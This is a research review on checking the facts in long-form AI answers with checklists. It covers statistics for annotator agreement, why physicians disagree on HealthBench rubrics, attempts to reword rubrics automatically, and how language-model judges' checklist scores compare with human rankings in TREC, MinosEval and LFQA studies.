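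People's overall judgements don't always work like weighted sums. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analysed 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in which reviewers scored several criteria and gave an overall rating. A weighted sum of these scores predicted the overall ratings worse than any of the more flexible models did, because the effect of a higher score on one criterion depended heavily on the other scores. Reviewers may have treated some criteria as requirements, although other habits could produce the same pattern. The reviewers were judging research papers, so the finding may not apply to checking facts in answers.

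Hard requirements can also give useful answers a score of zero, as happened under TREC's scoring. Aich and colleagues did not measure such requirements in their rubrics, and the weighting comparisons above did not test them.

The judge's errors also have a larger effect when a fact is required. On a list of 20 equally weighted items, one mistaken "not stated" lowers the score by 5 points, but on a required item it lowers the score to zero. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of stated facts, its errors are independent, and five facts are required, about 23% of perfect answers will fail ($1 - 0.95^5$). Required facts should therefore be few and precisely worded, and a person or a second judge should check any verdict that would fail an answer.

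## How far annotators agree and why they disagree

Asking a second person to check a verdict helps only if people usually reach the same verdict. Studies use several statistics to measure this agreement, and the same 100 verdicts can score 0.44 on one and 0.88 on another.

### What the agreement statistics measure

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which two annotators match. Some of these matches happen by chance. If each annotator marked a random 90% of items as "stated", they would still match on about 82% of items.

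Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of language-model judges with people, gives the usual formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $P_o$ is the raw agreement, $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of verdicts in which the first and second annotators use label $k$.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. It averages the agreement over all pairs of annotators and calculates chance from everyone's verdicts pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

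$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing verdicts. On an ordered scale, it can also count "stated" against "partly stated" as a smaller disagreement than "stated" against "not stated".

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance differently. With two labels, if $p$ is the average share of "stated" verdicts, then

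$$P_e = 2p(1-p)$$

This estimate of chance agreement is highest when the two labels are equally common and falls towards zero as one label becomes more common, whereas kappa's estimate rises.

Macro-F1 scores agreement on each label separately and then averages the scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The score for a label is twice the number of items both annotators gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two annotators used it. Macro-F1 does not correct for chance agreement.

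Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 items. Both say "stated" on 85 and "not stated" on 5, and they disagree on the other 10, five each way. In a second set of 100, they also disagree on 10, but they agree on "stated" and "not stated" for 45 items each.

| Statistic | 85 stated, 5 not stated, 10 split | 45 stated, 45 not stated, 10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement, as kappa estimates it | 82% | 50% |
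| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Kappa and alpha are almost identical here, but AC1 differs from them in the first set, where most verdicts have the same label. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that several common statistics coincide on yes-or-no verdicts.

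When one label is much more common than the others, annotators can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. Statisticians call this the paradox of high agreement but low kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and AC1 instead of kappa because one label dominates its test sets by design.

For a checklist, however, the low kappa is informative. The second annotator agrees with 85 of the first annotator's 90 "stated" labels but only 5 of the 10 "not stated" labels. The annotators therefore agree well on which facts are present but poorly on which are missing, and a checklist has to identify both. The AC1 of 0.88 does not show this problem. But kappa depends on very few items here. If the annotators had agreed on "not stated" for two of the ten disputed items, kappa would have been 0.59.

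The chemistry answers in RiceChem show the same effect in real data. In one run that *Autorubric* reports, a language model and the human grader agreed on 27 of 29 answers for each of several criteria. Kappa was 0.85 for one of these criteria, 0.47 for another and zero for a third. A judge that marked every answer as meeting the third criterion would have got the same result, because kappa is always zero when one annotator gives every answer the same mark.

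Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa across a whole study. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers by preference rather than by facts. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The best judge had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, which implies that chance agreement was 69%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that some sets of safety verdicts had high raw agreement but chance-corrected agreement near or below zero. It recommends reporting both.

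A study should also publish the full table of verdicts, showing how often both annotators said "stated", how often both said "not stated" and how often they split each way, so that readers can calculate all these statistics. Rao and Callison-Burch add that a study should state its scale, how it treated ties and abstentions, how many items received a usable verdict, and whether it pooled the verdicts or averaged over groups. Pooling can hide large differences between groups. In a second run on RiceChem, kappa was 0.59 over all verdicts, but 0.44 on one exam question and 0.83 on another.

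### Agreement on which facts belong in the list

There is little direct evidence on this first step. In the TREC procedure, as Pradeep and colleagues describe it, one assessor writes the list for a question and then decides which items are vital, so there is no second list to compare. NIST assessors wrote 20 lists by hand, but Pradeep and colleagues compared these with automatically generated lists, not with other assessors' lists.

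Indirect evidence suggests that people would choose different facts. In the pyramid method, people who summarised the same documents mentioned many facts that nobody else included. Assessors can also overlook facts that they would accept as important. The *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes a comparison of systems that write reports from documents in other languages. While grading the reports, assessors recorded sentences that answered a question missing from the list.

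Kappa is a poor statistic for comparing two lists because it depends on how many facts both writers left out, which nobody can count. The two historians who described the Titanic each listed five facts, three of them the same. Kappa over the seven distinct facts they listed is -0.40, which suggests that they agreed less than expected by chance. Including 93 true facts that neither of them listed raises kappa to 0.58.

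A better measure is F1 for the listed facts alone, which is twice the number of shared facts divided by the combined length of the two lists. For the historians it is 0.60, no matter how many facts are on neither list. Someone would still have to decide whether differently worded items state the same fact, so a study of independent lists would also need to measure agreement on those decisions.

### Agreement on importance

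When annotators label the same list of items, standard agreement statistics apply. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to list the essential facts for 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o split the experts' explanations into single statements and then chose the essential ones. To check its choices, a medical student labelled all 293 statements from seven of the questions.

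The student and GPT-4o agreed on 80.9% of the statements (kappa 0.554) and disagreed on 56, an average of eight per question. An answer's recall over essential items could therefore depend noticeably on who labelled the list.

The test used only one student and seven questions, and it doesn't show whose labels were better. It also compares a person with a model, so it doesn't measure agreement between people. K-QA gives no figure for this either, because its doctors settled the labels by discussion. But people do disagree about importance, as the split TREC labels for Prince Edward's wedding showed.

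### Agreement on verdicts

Verdicts have received much more study. Manes and colleagues randomly chose 50 model answers to K-QA questions, with 402 statements to check against them. Three physicians decided whether the answer entailed each statement, contradicted it or did neither. On average, two physicians agreed on 83.2% of the statements, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.70. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 44%, so no label dominated and the paradox doesn't arise.

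GPT-4, acting as the judge, matched the majority of the physicians on 83.0% of the statements. Manes and colleagues take this as evidence that it can perform about as well as a physician. But the 83.2% agreement between two individual physicians is not a comparable figure, because a majority vote cancels out some individual errors. If at least two physicians agreed on every statement, each physician matched the majority about 92% of the time. That figure is too high for a fair comparison with GPT-4, because each physician's own vote helped form the majority.

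Comparing the judge with one physician at a time would be fairer. *Judge's Verdict* uses a similar test, in which a judge passes if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average in the paper's data, 0.801.

Kim and colleagues also measured agreement on whether answers contained the essential facts. A different annotator rejudged 328 of these cases without seeing the original labels, and alpha was 0.742. They merged full and partial support into one label before calculating alpha, so it doesn't count disagreements about whether an answer states a fact fully or only partly.

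Alpha was only 0.512 when annotators judged whether each statement in an answer was true, compared with 0.742 when they judged whether the answer covered each essential fact. Annotators may still have disagreed less often about truth than about coverage. Among statements that cited a retrieved passage, 85% to 97% were factual, depending on the model and on whether the passage was relevant. If 93% of all statements were factual, an alpha of 0.512 would mean raw agreement of about 94%. If answers covered 60% of the essential facts, an alpha of 0.742 would mean raw agreement of about 88%. On these assumptions, annotators would seldom have disagreed about whether a statement was true, but they would have agreed poorly on which few statements were false.

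#### General rubrics

Other large studies use general rubrics. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two groups of physicians grade answers from 11 models to 250 Chinese medical cases. Each case had 30 yes-or-no criteria, some on clinical facts and others on matters such as communication and safety. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the other had 45, mostly more senior. This produced 82,500 pairs of verdicts.

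Macro-F1 between the groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models and averaged 0.772. Zheng and colleagues chose macro-F1 because it gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Each group marked slightly more than half of the criteria as met, so macro-F1 is close to raw agreement here, and 0.772 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54.

Agreement was lowest on answers from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zheng and colleagues found that many of the disputed answers were broadly plausible but left important points implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. The choice of graders may also have affected agreement. In the senior group, 21 to 31 physicians graded each of the four models with the highest agreement, while 4 to 12 graded each of the others.

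Zheng and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. Its macro-F1 was 0.844 with one group and 0.808 with the other, higher than the groups' average with each other. Agreement between people is not a strict upper limit for a judge, because a judge can learn what physicians have in common without copying their individual errors. If two physicians each independently depart from a shared standard on 12% of verdicts, they agree with each other on 79%, but a judge that always follows the standard agrees with each of them on 88%. The test used answers from new models but not necessarily new cases, so the judge's training data may have included the same criteria.

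#### Agreement by weight

*Autorubric* examined whether two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, agree more on important criteria. Both graded reports by three AI research tools on 65 questions. AI researchers wrote the criteria, which cover explanation and analysis as well as facts, and weighted each from 1 to 3.

| Weight | Pairs of verdicts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
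| 2 (supporting point) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core finding) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |
| All | 2,793 | 78.5% | 0.532 |

Agreement was lowest on the least important criteria but didn't rise steadily with weight. On reports by Gemini DeepResearch, the highest-scoring tool, raw agreement rose from 73.0% on the lightest criteria to 77.2% on the heaviest, while kappa fell from 0.417 to 0.314. The agreement expected by chance must have risen from about 54% to 67%, so part of the fall in kappa comes from a more uneven mix of verdicts.

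Disagreement also seemed to depend on the type of criterion. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. They disagreed on 11 of 30 verdicts about quantities, which suggests that numerical items are not always easy to judge, although the sample is small. A keyword search sorted the criteria into types, so these groups are rough.

#### Fact lists and general rubrics compared

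Another large set of human verdicts comes from HealthBench, the medical conversations with general rubrics. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Each case is one answer judged on one criterion, usually by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", chance agreement would be about 65%, which puts kappa at about 0.37.

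The table sets these results side by side. The figures marked as estimates follow from the published shares of each label.

| Source | Material | Annotators | Agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manes and colleagues | fact lists | three physicians | 83.2% | 0.70 |
| Kim and colleagues | essential facts | residents and fellows | not given | 0.74 |
| Zheng and colleagues | general rubrics | two groups of physicians | macro-F1 of 0.77 | about 0.54 (estimate) |
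| Borgohain and Mariathas | general rubrics | 186 physicians | 77.5% of cases unanimous | about 0.37 (estimate) |
| *Autorubric* | general rubrics | two language models | 78.5% | 0.53 |

Physicians agreed more on fact lists than on general rubrics, which may be because it is easier to decide whether an answer states a fact than whether it responds appropriately. But the evidence for fact lists is narrow, since both studies are medical and half of Kim and colleagues' questions came from K-QA. The answers, questions and number of labels also differed between studies.

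### Why physicians disagree

To find out where the differences come from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded each HealthBench verdict as 1 for "met" or 0 for "not met" and analyzed the variance. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained.

The small share for physicians means that few of them were consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The two language models in *Autorubric* did differ in overall strictness. In 75% of their disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion as met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Adjusting one judge's threshold can correct this kind of difference, but it would do little to reduce disagreement among the physicians.

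Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as disagreement specific to each case. It must also include real differences between answers, because their calculation accounts only for the physician and the criterion. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the verdicts on the two answers differ even when every physician agrees.

A rough estimate can separate case-specific disagreement from real differences between answers. Pairs of physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases, and half of that rate, 0.11, is the variance between verdicts on the same case. This is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% due to physicians' general strictness leaves about 58% as case-specific disagreement, which is still by far the largest part. The rest of the 81.8% remainder, about 23 points, reflects real differences between answers.

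#### Criteria and borderline answers

The criterion being judged affected how often answers passed more than it affected how often physicians disagreed. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. Replacing a few troublesome criteria would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

The wording of the criteria had a small effect on disagreement. Three language models sorted the criteria into factual, procedural and normative, where normative criteria ask for a value judgement. About 70% were normative. Physicians disagreed somewhat more on cases with more normative language, but a statistical model that included this measure and the lengths of the criterion and the answer explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. A list of facts avoids these value judgements, but the results suggest that annotators would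 still disagree a good deal.

Physicians also disagreed more about mediocre answers than about clearly good or bad ones. They split on 1.9% of cases when nearly all verdicts on an answer were favourable, and on 38.5% when fewer than half were. Part of this pattern arises because the same verdicts measure both quality and disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the case in question from the measure of quality, the effect remained but explained only 3.0% of the variation.

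#### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The clearest finding concerns the patient's question. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty is reducible if it comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which more information could resolve, and irreducible if medicine has no settled answer.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
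|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when information was missing or ambiguous (odds ratio 2.55). When a patient leaves out their age, for example, one physician may accept advice for an adult while another expects a question about age. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good answer should state that uncertainty.

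A second set of labels supports this finding. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough context. Neither comparison proves that the missing information caused the disagreement, because conversations with missing context may also have had criteria that were harder to judge. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

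K-QA excluded questions that depended on a patient's history or earlier conversation, such as whether an allergic reaction could be related to "my age". This may be one reason its physicians agreed more often than those in HealthBench. Someone building a fact checklist can also exclude such questions, or add the missing details to them before an expert writes the reference answers.

#### Unexplained disagreement

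Most of the disagreement in HealthBench remains unexplained. Some of it may arise because the same physician would give a different verdict on another day. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure this. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline diagnosis, and reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. About 94% of the HealthBench cases had only two physicians, so there is no majority when they disagree.

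Sometimes two verdicts are both reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that criteria often have several valid interpretations, while most studies make annotators choose one label. If an answer says that "many hundreds drowned" on the Titanic, two annotators may each find both "partly stated" and "not stated" defensible. If they choose different labels, the study records a disagreement even though they hold the same view.

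Annotators may also follow a rule that the criterion doesn't mention. One RiceChem question has a criterion for fully explaining a relationship and another for partly explaining it. On the second, the language model matched the human grader on only 5 of 32 answers, because it tended to give credit where the grader had not. The grader probably gave two points for a full explanation or one point for a partial one, but not both. A judge that sees each criterion separately lacks the information to apply this rule.

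### Whether clearer wording helps

A missing rule like this suggests an obvious remedy, which is to find the criteria on which annotators disagree and rewrite them. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested an automatic version of this idea with five language models as judges:

1. A language model splits each rubric into smaller criteria.
2. The five judges apply every criterion to a sample of texts.
3. A program finds the criteria on which pairs of judges differ most often, and selects at most five and no more than half of those for each quality being graded.
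4. The editor, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrites the selected criteria after seeing the disputed texts and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the program adds examples that all five judges passed or failed.

Han and Kim used human labels only after the rewriting, to check whether the judges had come to agree more with people. They tested the method on news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chatbot dialogue (USR), all with general rubrics. The measure of agreement with people differs between the datasets, so those figures are comparable only within a row.

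| Test set | Agreement among judges (alpha), original | Agreement among judges (alpha), rewritten | Agreement with people, original | Agreement with people, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| HealthBench | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.681 | 0.659 |
| USR | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.730 | 0.735 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges on SummEval by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). As a control, Han and Kim had the same editor rewrite an equal number of other criteria. Agreement hardly changed, so the gain came from choosing the disputed criteria rather than from editing alone. The judges' agreement with the human experts did not detectably change.

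The rewriting had no clear effect on the other two sets. On HealthBench, the editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the cases, so even a useful change would have been hard to detect. The small rise on USR was below the threshold Han and Kim had set in advance.

On all three sets, the judges' verdicts were slightly closer to people's when the editor had rewritten the undisputed criteria than when it had rewritten the disputed ones, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

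The SummEval result makes sense if the editor settled ambiguities without knowing how the human annotators had understood them. Suppose judges disagree about whether "over a thousand deaths" satisfies the item "about 1,500 people died". An editor could rewrite the item to accept any figure above a thousand, or to require one close to 1,500. Either version would make the judges agree more with one another, but only one would match the annotators' reading.

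A judge can also understand a rule and still misapply it, and clearer wording doesn't help with that. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded an answer consisting only of follow-up questions against a HealthBench criterion that required the answer not to ask the user for more information. It correctly explained that the answer failed the criterion, then marked the criterion as met. The same mistake could occur with a fact checklist item such as "does not recommend taking both drugs".

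Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear criteria, then consulting the original instructions or a small set of human labels to decide what each one should mean.

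## How checklist scores compare with human judgements of answers

Checklist scores can rank answers differently from people even when the language model judge and the human annotators agree on most verdicts. Researchers have tested the scores in two ways. Some compare a language model's results with people's results on the same checklist. Others ask people which answers are better overall and check whether those answers also get higher checklist scores. Even if a model matches people's checklist results perfectly, its scores can still differ from their overall judgement, because neither set of results covers anything missing from the list.

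### Ranking systems with automatic and human-run checklists

Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human-run checklists on entries to TREC's 2024 track for systems that look up documents before they answer. They used 45 runs (a run is one system's answers to all the queries) and the 56 queries whose checklists NIST assessors had edited or written. The assessor who prepared a checklist also judged answers against it, without seeing a model's verdicts. In the automatic version, GPT-4o wrote every checklist and judged every answer.

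A run's score is its average over the queries. The table gives Kendall's tau between the automatic and the human-run rankings of the runs.

| Human-run checklist | Queries | Tau, essential facts | Tau, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited lists | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Edited lists, smaller set | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Manual lists | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

The 45 runs form 990 pairs. If no scores tie, a tau of 0.887 means the two methods disagree about which run is better in about 56 pairs (6%), and a tau of 0.727 means they disagree in about 135 (14%). Pradeep and colleagues write that correlations like those for the edited lists would be enough to validate a measure by the usual standards of retrieval research.

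Part of the gap between edited and manual lists comes from the number of queries. With only 20 queries, tau for the edited lists fell from 0.887 to 0.826, still about 0.10 above the 0.727 for manual lists. The remaining difference may have arisen because GPT-4o's drafts influenced the assessors who edited them. The manual figure is therefore the better guide to how an automatic checklist compares with one that people write independently, although the queries also differed.

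### Ranking the answers to one query

Agreement was much lower when Pradeep and colleagues ranked the 45 answers to each query separately. For essential facts and edited lists, tau averaged 0.490 within queries. If there are no ties, the two methods order about one pair of answers in four differently. Across both kinds of human-run list and both scores, the average ranged from 0.360 to 0.539.

The lists caused much of this disagreement. When GPT-4o gave verdicts on the assessors' edited lists instead of its own, the average tau within queries rose from 0.490 to 0.662, which means that about one pair of answers in six was still in the wrong order. Tau over all the individual answers, pooled across queries, rose from 0.328 to 0.599. Agreement on single answers also improved when GPT-4o used the manual lists. Having people prepare the lists and automating only the verdicts saves a good deal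 of labour, because an assessor prepares each list once but would have to check it against every system's answer.

Averaging over queries hides errors on single answers because many of them cancel out. Suppose one system beats another by 5 points on every query when people run the checklist. Suppose also that the automatic estimate of this gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single query, the automatic checklist would put the two answers in the wrong order about 40% of the time. Over *n* queries with independent errors, the standard deviation of the average is

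$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{36}} \approx 3.3$$

so with 36 queries, the wrong system would come out ahead only about 7% of the time. The errors on single answers are as large as before, but they no longer show in the ranking of systems. Averaging doesn't help with an error that favours the same system on every query, such as a preference for long answers.

The judge may not cause all the disagreement within queries. The edited lists have about 8.6 essential facts each, so one changed verdict moves a score by about 12 points and can reorder several answers with similar scores. Pradeep and colleagues also had only one assessor's verdicts on each answer, so they couldn't tell how closely two assessors would have agreed. They still advise against using the automatic scores to diagnose individual answers.

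### How the model's verdicts differ from people's

The table shows how GPT-4o and the assessors divided their verdicts on the same answers and the same lists.

| Lists | Verdicts by | Stated (%) | Partly stated (%) | Not stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | assessors | 35.6 | 6.6 | 57.9 |
| Edited | GPT-4o | 27.2 | 18.7 | 54.1 |
| Manual | assessors | 33.6 | 3.5 | 62.9 |
| Manual | GPT-4o | 24.6 | 17.6 | 57.8 |

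GPT-4o used "partly stated" about three times as often as the assessors on edited lists and five times as often on manual ones. Pradeep and colleagues describe the model as somewhat stricter than people, but it was also more generous on some items. On the edited lists, GPT-4o and the assessors both chose "stated" for 23.8% of the items and "not stated" for 47.6%. Given these figures and the totals in the table, the assessors must have chosen "stated" and GPT-4o "partly stated" for at least 5% of all items. For at least another 7%, the assessors must have chosen "not stated" and GPT-4o "partly stated".

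Strict scoring removes some of these differences because it treats "partly stated" as "not stated". Under strict scoring, the published shares imply that GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on about 85% of items in the edited lists (kappa about 0.65) and 86% in the manual lists (kappa about 0.66). These kappa values are compatible with both the good ranking of systems and the poor ranking of single answers.

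Pradeep and colleagues warn that the strictness may depend on the model and the prompt, and results from the following year support this. The 2025 track replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences. One asked about athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence, the business side of sport, and changes in equipment and training. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* gives two sets of scores for 20 runs on 22 such requests, one based on assessors' verdicts and the other on GPT-4.1's. Both sets use the same edited lists.

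In 2025, the model was more lenient than the assessors. The average score over essential facts was 0.25 with the assessors' verdicts and 0.34 with GPT-4.1's, and every run scored higher with the model. In 2024, strict scores over all facts were about 8 points lower with GPT-4o than with the assessors. The model, the requests and the set of facts all changed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. But a correction based on the 2024 results would have moved the model's 2025 scores further from the assessors' scores.

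The model's leniency also varied between runs, from 3 points for one to 16 for another. One run fell from 9th place with the assessors' verdicts to 14th with the model's. Across all 20 runs, tau calculated from the published scores is about 0.84 when only the verdicts are automatic, about 0.78 when a model also writes the lists, and about 0.8 when models select the source passages as well. These figures come from rounded scores for a small number of runs, so the differences between them mean little. The *Overview* itself, which also looks at single answers, finds that agreement is closest when the lists are edited and the verdicts are automatic, and weakest when the whole process is automated.

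### What people judged in studies of whole answers

Reproducing an assessor's checklist does not show that the checklist measures what people value in an answer. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this most directly, by comparing scores based on key facts with people's rankings of whole answers. For *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), people chose the better of two answers by comparing both with a reference. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) gathered 1.3 million preferences between answers from existing collections. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested yes-or-no questions about the general quality of a text.

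| Study | What people judged | Was a list of reference facts tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Fan, Wang and colleagues | overall quality of six answers, ranked without ties | yes, on factual questions |
| Fan, Ling and colleagues | which of two answers is more accurate and complete, given a reference | no |
| Jahan and colleagues | which of two answers they preferred | no |
| Lee and colleagues | qualities such as coherence and fluency | no |

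Only the first study can show directly how well a fact list predicts people's overall judgement. The others help explain where people's preferences differ from fact-based scores.

### Scores from key facts and rankings of whole answers

Fan, Wang and colleagues designed MinosEval on the assumption that fact lists suit only some questions. A language model first separates factual questions, such as whom the Taj Mahal honours and when it was built, from others, such as how to reply to a friend under stress. For a factual question, the language model extracts key facts from the reference answer. A small entailment model then compares the answer under test with each fact. If $K$ is the set of key facts, the score is

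$$S = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}(e_k - c_k)$$

where $e_k$ is the probability that the answer entails fact *k* and $c_k$ is the probability that it contradicts it. The score runs from -1 to 1, and every fact has the same weight. This is entailment minus contradiction with probabilities in place of verdicts.

Suppose an answer gives the Titanic's death toll as 150. The entailment model might assign probabilities of 0.02 to entailment and 0.95 to contradiction, so this fact would contribute -0.93 to the sum. A vague statement that many hundreds drowned might contribute 0.2. Because the probabilities vary continuously, two answers rarely tie.

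For the remaining questions, MinosEval uses sample answers instead of a fact list. A language model writes five, ranging from excellent to bad, and refers to them when ranking all the answers under test.

Fan, Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,088 Chinese questions, each with answers from six models. Of these, 683 came from AlignBench, a general test of chatbots, and 405 from China's college entrance exam, the Gaokao. A doctoral student, two master's students and GPT-4o each ranked the answers by quality, then the group settled on a final order. The students could look facts up online and changed GPT-4o's ranking in 98.39% of cases. But GPT-4o also wrote one of the six answers and extracted the key facts, so the human rankings are not fully independent of the method.

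The table gives the average Kendall's tau with the human rankings.

| Method | AlignBench, factual | AlignBench, other | Gaokao, factual | Gaokao, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Language model marks each answer separately | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Language model ranks all six answers together | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| MinosEval, questions sorted by model | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
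| MinosEval, questions sorted by people | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The last row is the clearest test because every factual question in it has a score from key facts. On these questions, the scores agreed with human judgements slightly better than did the rankings of a language model that saw all six answers together. The agreement was still modest. A tau of 0.45 means that about four of the 15 possible pairs of answers were in a different order from the human ranking.

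When key facts were used for every question in AlignBench, tau fell to 0.25. Since the method reached 0.45 on the factual questions, it must have averaged about 0.09 on the others, little better than ranking the answers at random. A reference joke or letter contains few facts that another good joke or letter would need to repeat.

Splitting the reference into facts made a large difference. When the entailment model instead compared whole answers with whole references, tau on AlignBench's factual questions was only about 0.18.

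Agreement with human rankings was again much higher for whole systems than for single answers. Averaged over AlignBench, MinosEval ranked the six models in the same order as people did, except that it swapped the fourth and fifth. This gives a tau of 0.87, compared with 0.45 for ranking answers within each question. AlpacaEval, which judges answers without a list of key facts, also swapped only one pair of models, so a nearly correct order of six models is weak evidence that key facts capture what people value.

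### Judging accuracy and completeness against a reference

For LFQA-E, people had to judge answers on facts rather than general appeal. Fan, Ling and colleagues collected 1,618 questions with 7,323 pairs of answers, in English and Chinese. The English questions came from a Reddit forum for plain explanations, and the top-ranked answer to each was used as the reference. The Chinese questions came from examinations. Two experts reviewed each reference, and the researchers discarded it if either expert found it invalid.

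Annotators picked out the key information in the reference, looked for similar statements in both answers, and chose the better answer or declared a tie, in effect applying an unwritten checklist. The researchers had three other annotators, all with doctorates, repeat the task to see how well they could match these labels. The table shows how often these three and various automatic methods chose the same option as the original annotators.

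| Method | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| o1-mini | 62.9 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| Auto-J, a model trained to judge | 66.8 | 51.9 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 55.5 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Length alone | 42.8 | 52.6 | 47.7 |

GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the paper, averaged 62.5%. Newer models may do better. The researchers deliberately made the pairs difficult by choosing human answers with similar votes or marks and model answers from two models of similar ability.

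Fan, Ling and colleagues gave the models the reference but no list of facts, so the results don't measure how well a checklist would do. In an analysis of o1-mini's and DeepSeek-V3's errors, most came from failing to identify the key points or to discount irrelevant or incorrect details. A checklist might help because it identifies the key points in advance, although it catches an incorrect detail only if the detail contradicts an item.

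The models also rarely recognised ties. When people judged two answers equal, GPT-4o did the same in only 9.2% of the English cases and 14.6% of the Chinese ones, and no other model in that comparison did better. Checklist scores tie whenever two answers earn the same points, so a checklist might handle ties better. But a long checklist could score two answers differently because of a minor fact that people would ignore.

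### General preference and text quality

The preferences in LFQA-HP-1M reflect general appeal. Jahan and colleagues combined three sources, the largest of which uses votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In that source, the preferred answer is the comment that scored higher than another despite being posted later. The other two contain people's direct choices between answers. Most voters had no reference answer, and a vote doesn't show whether the voter checked any facts.

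To find out what predicts these preferences, Jahan and colleagues measured nine qualities of the answers in a sample of 5,074 pairs. They then fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the preferred answer from how the two answers differ in these qualities.

| Quality | Weight in the prediction |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
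| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | -0.04 |
| Relevance | -0.31 |

The model predicted the preferred answer in 68.3% of test pairs, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o. Completeness was one of the strongest predictors, which is encouraging for checklists. But here completeness means addressing every part of the question, which is not the same as stating the facts in a reference.

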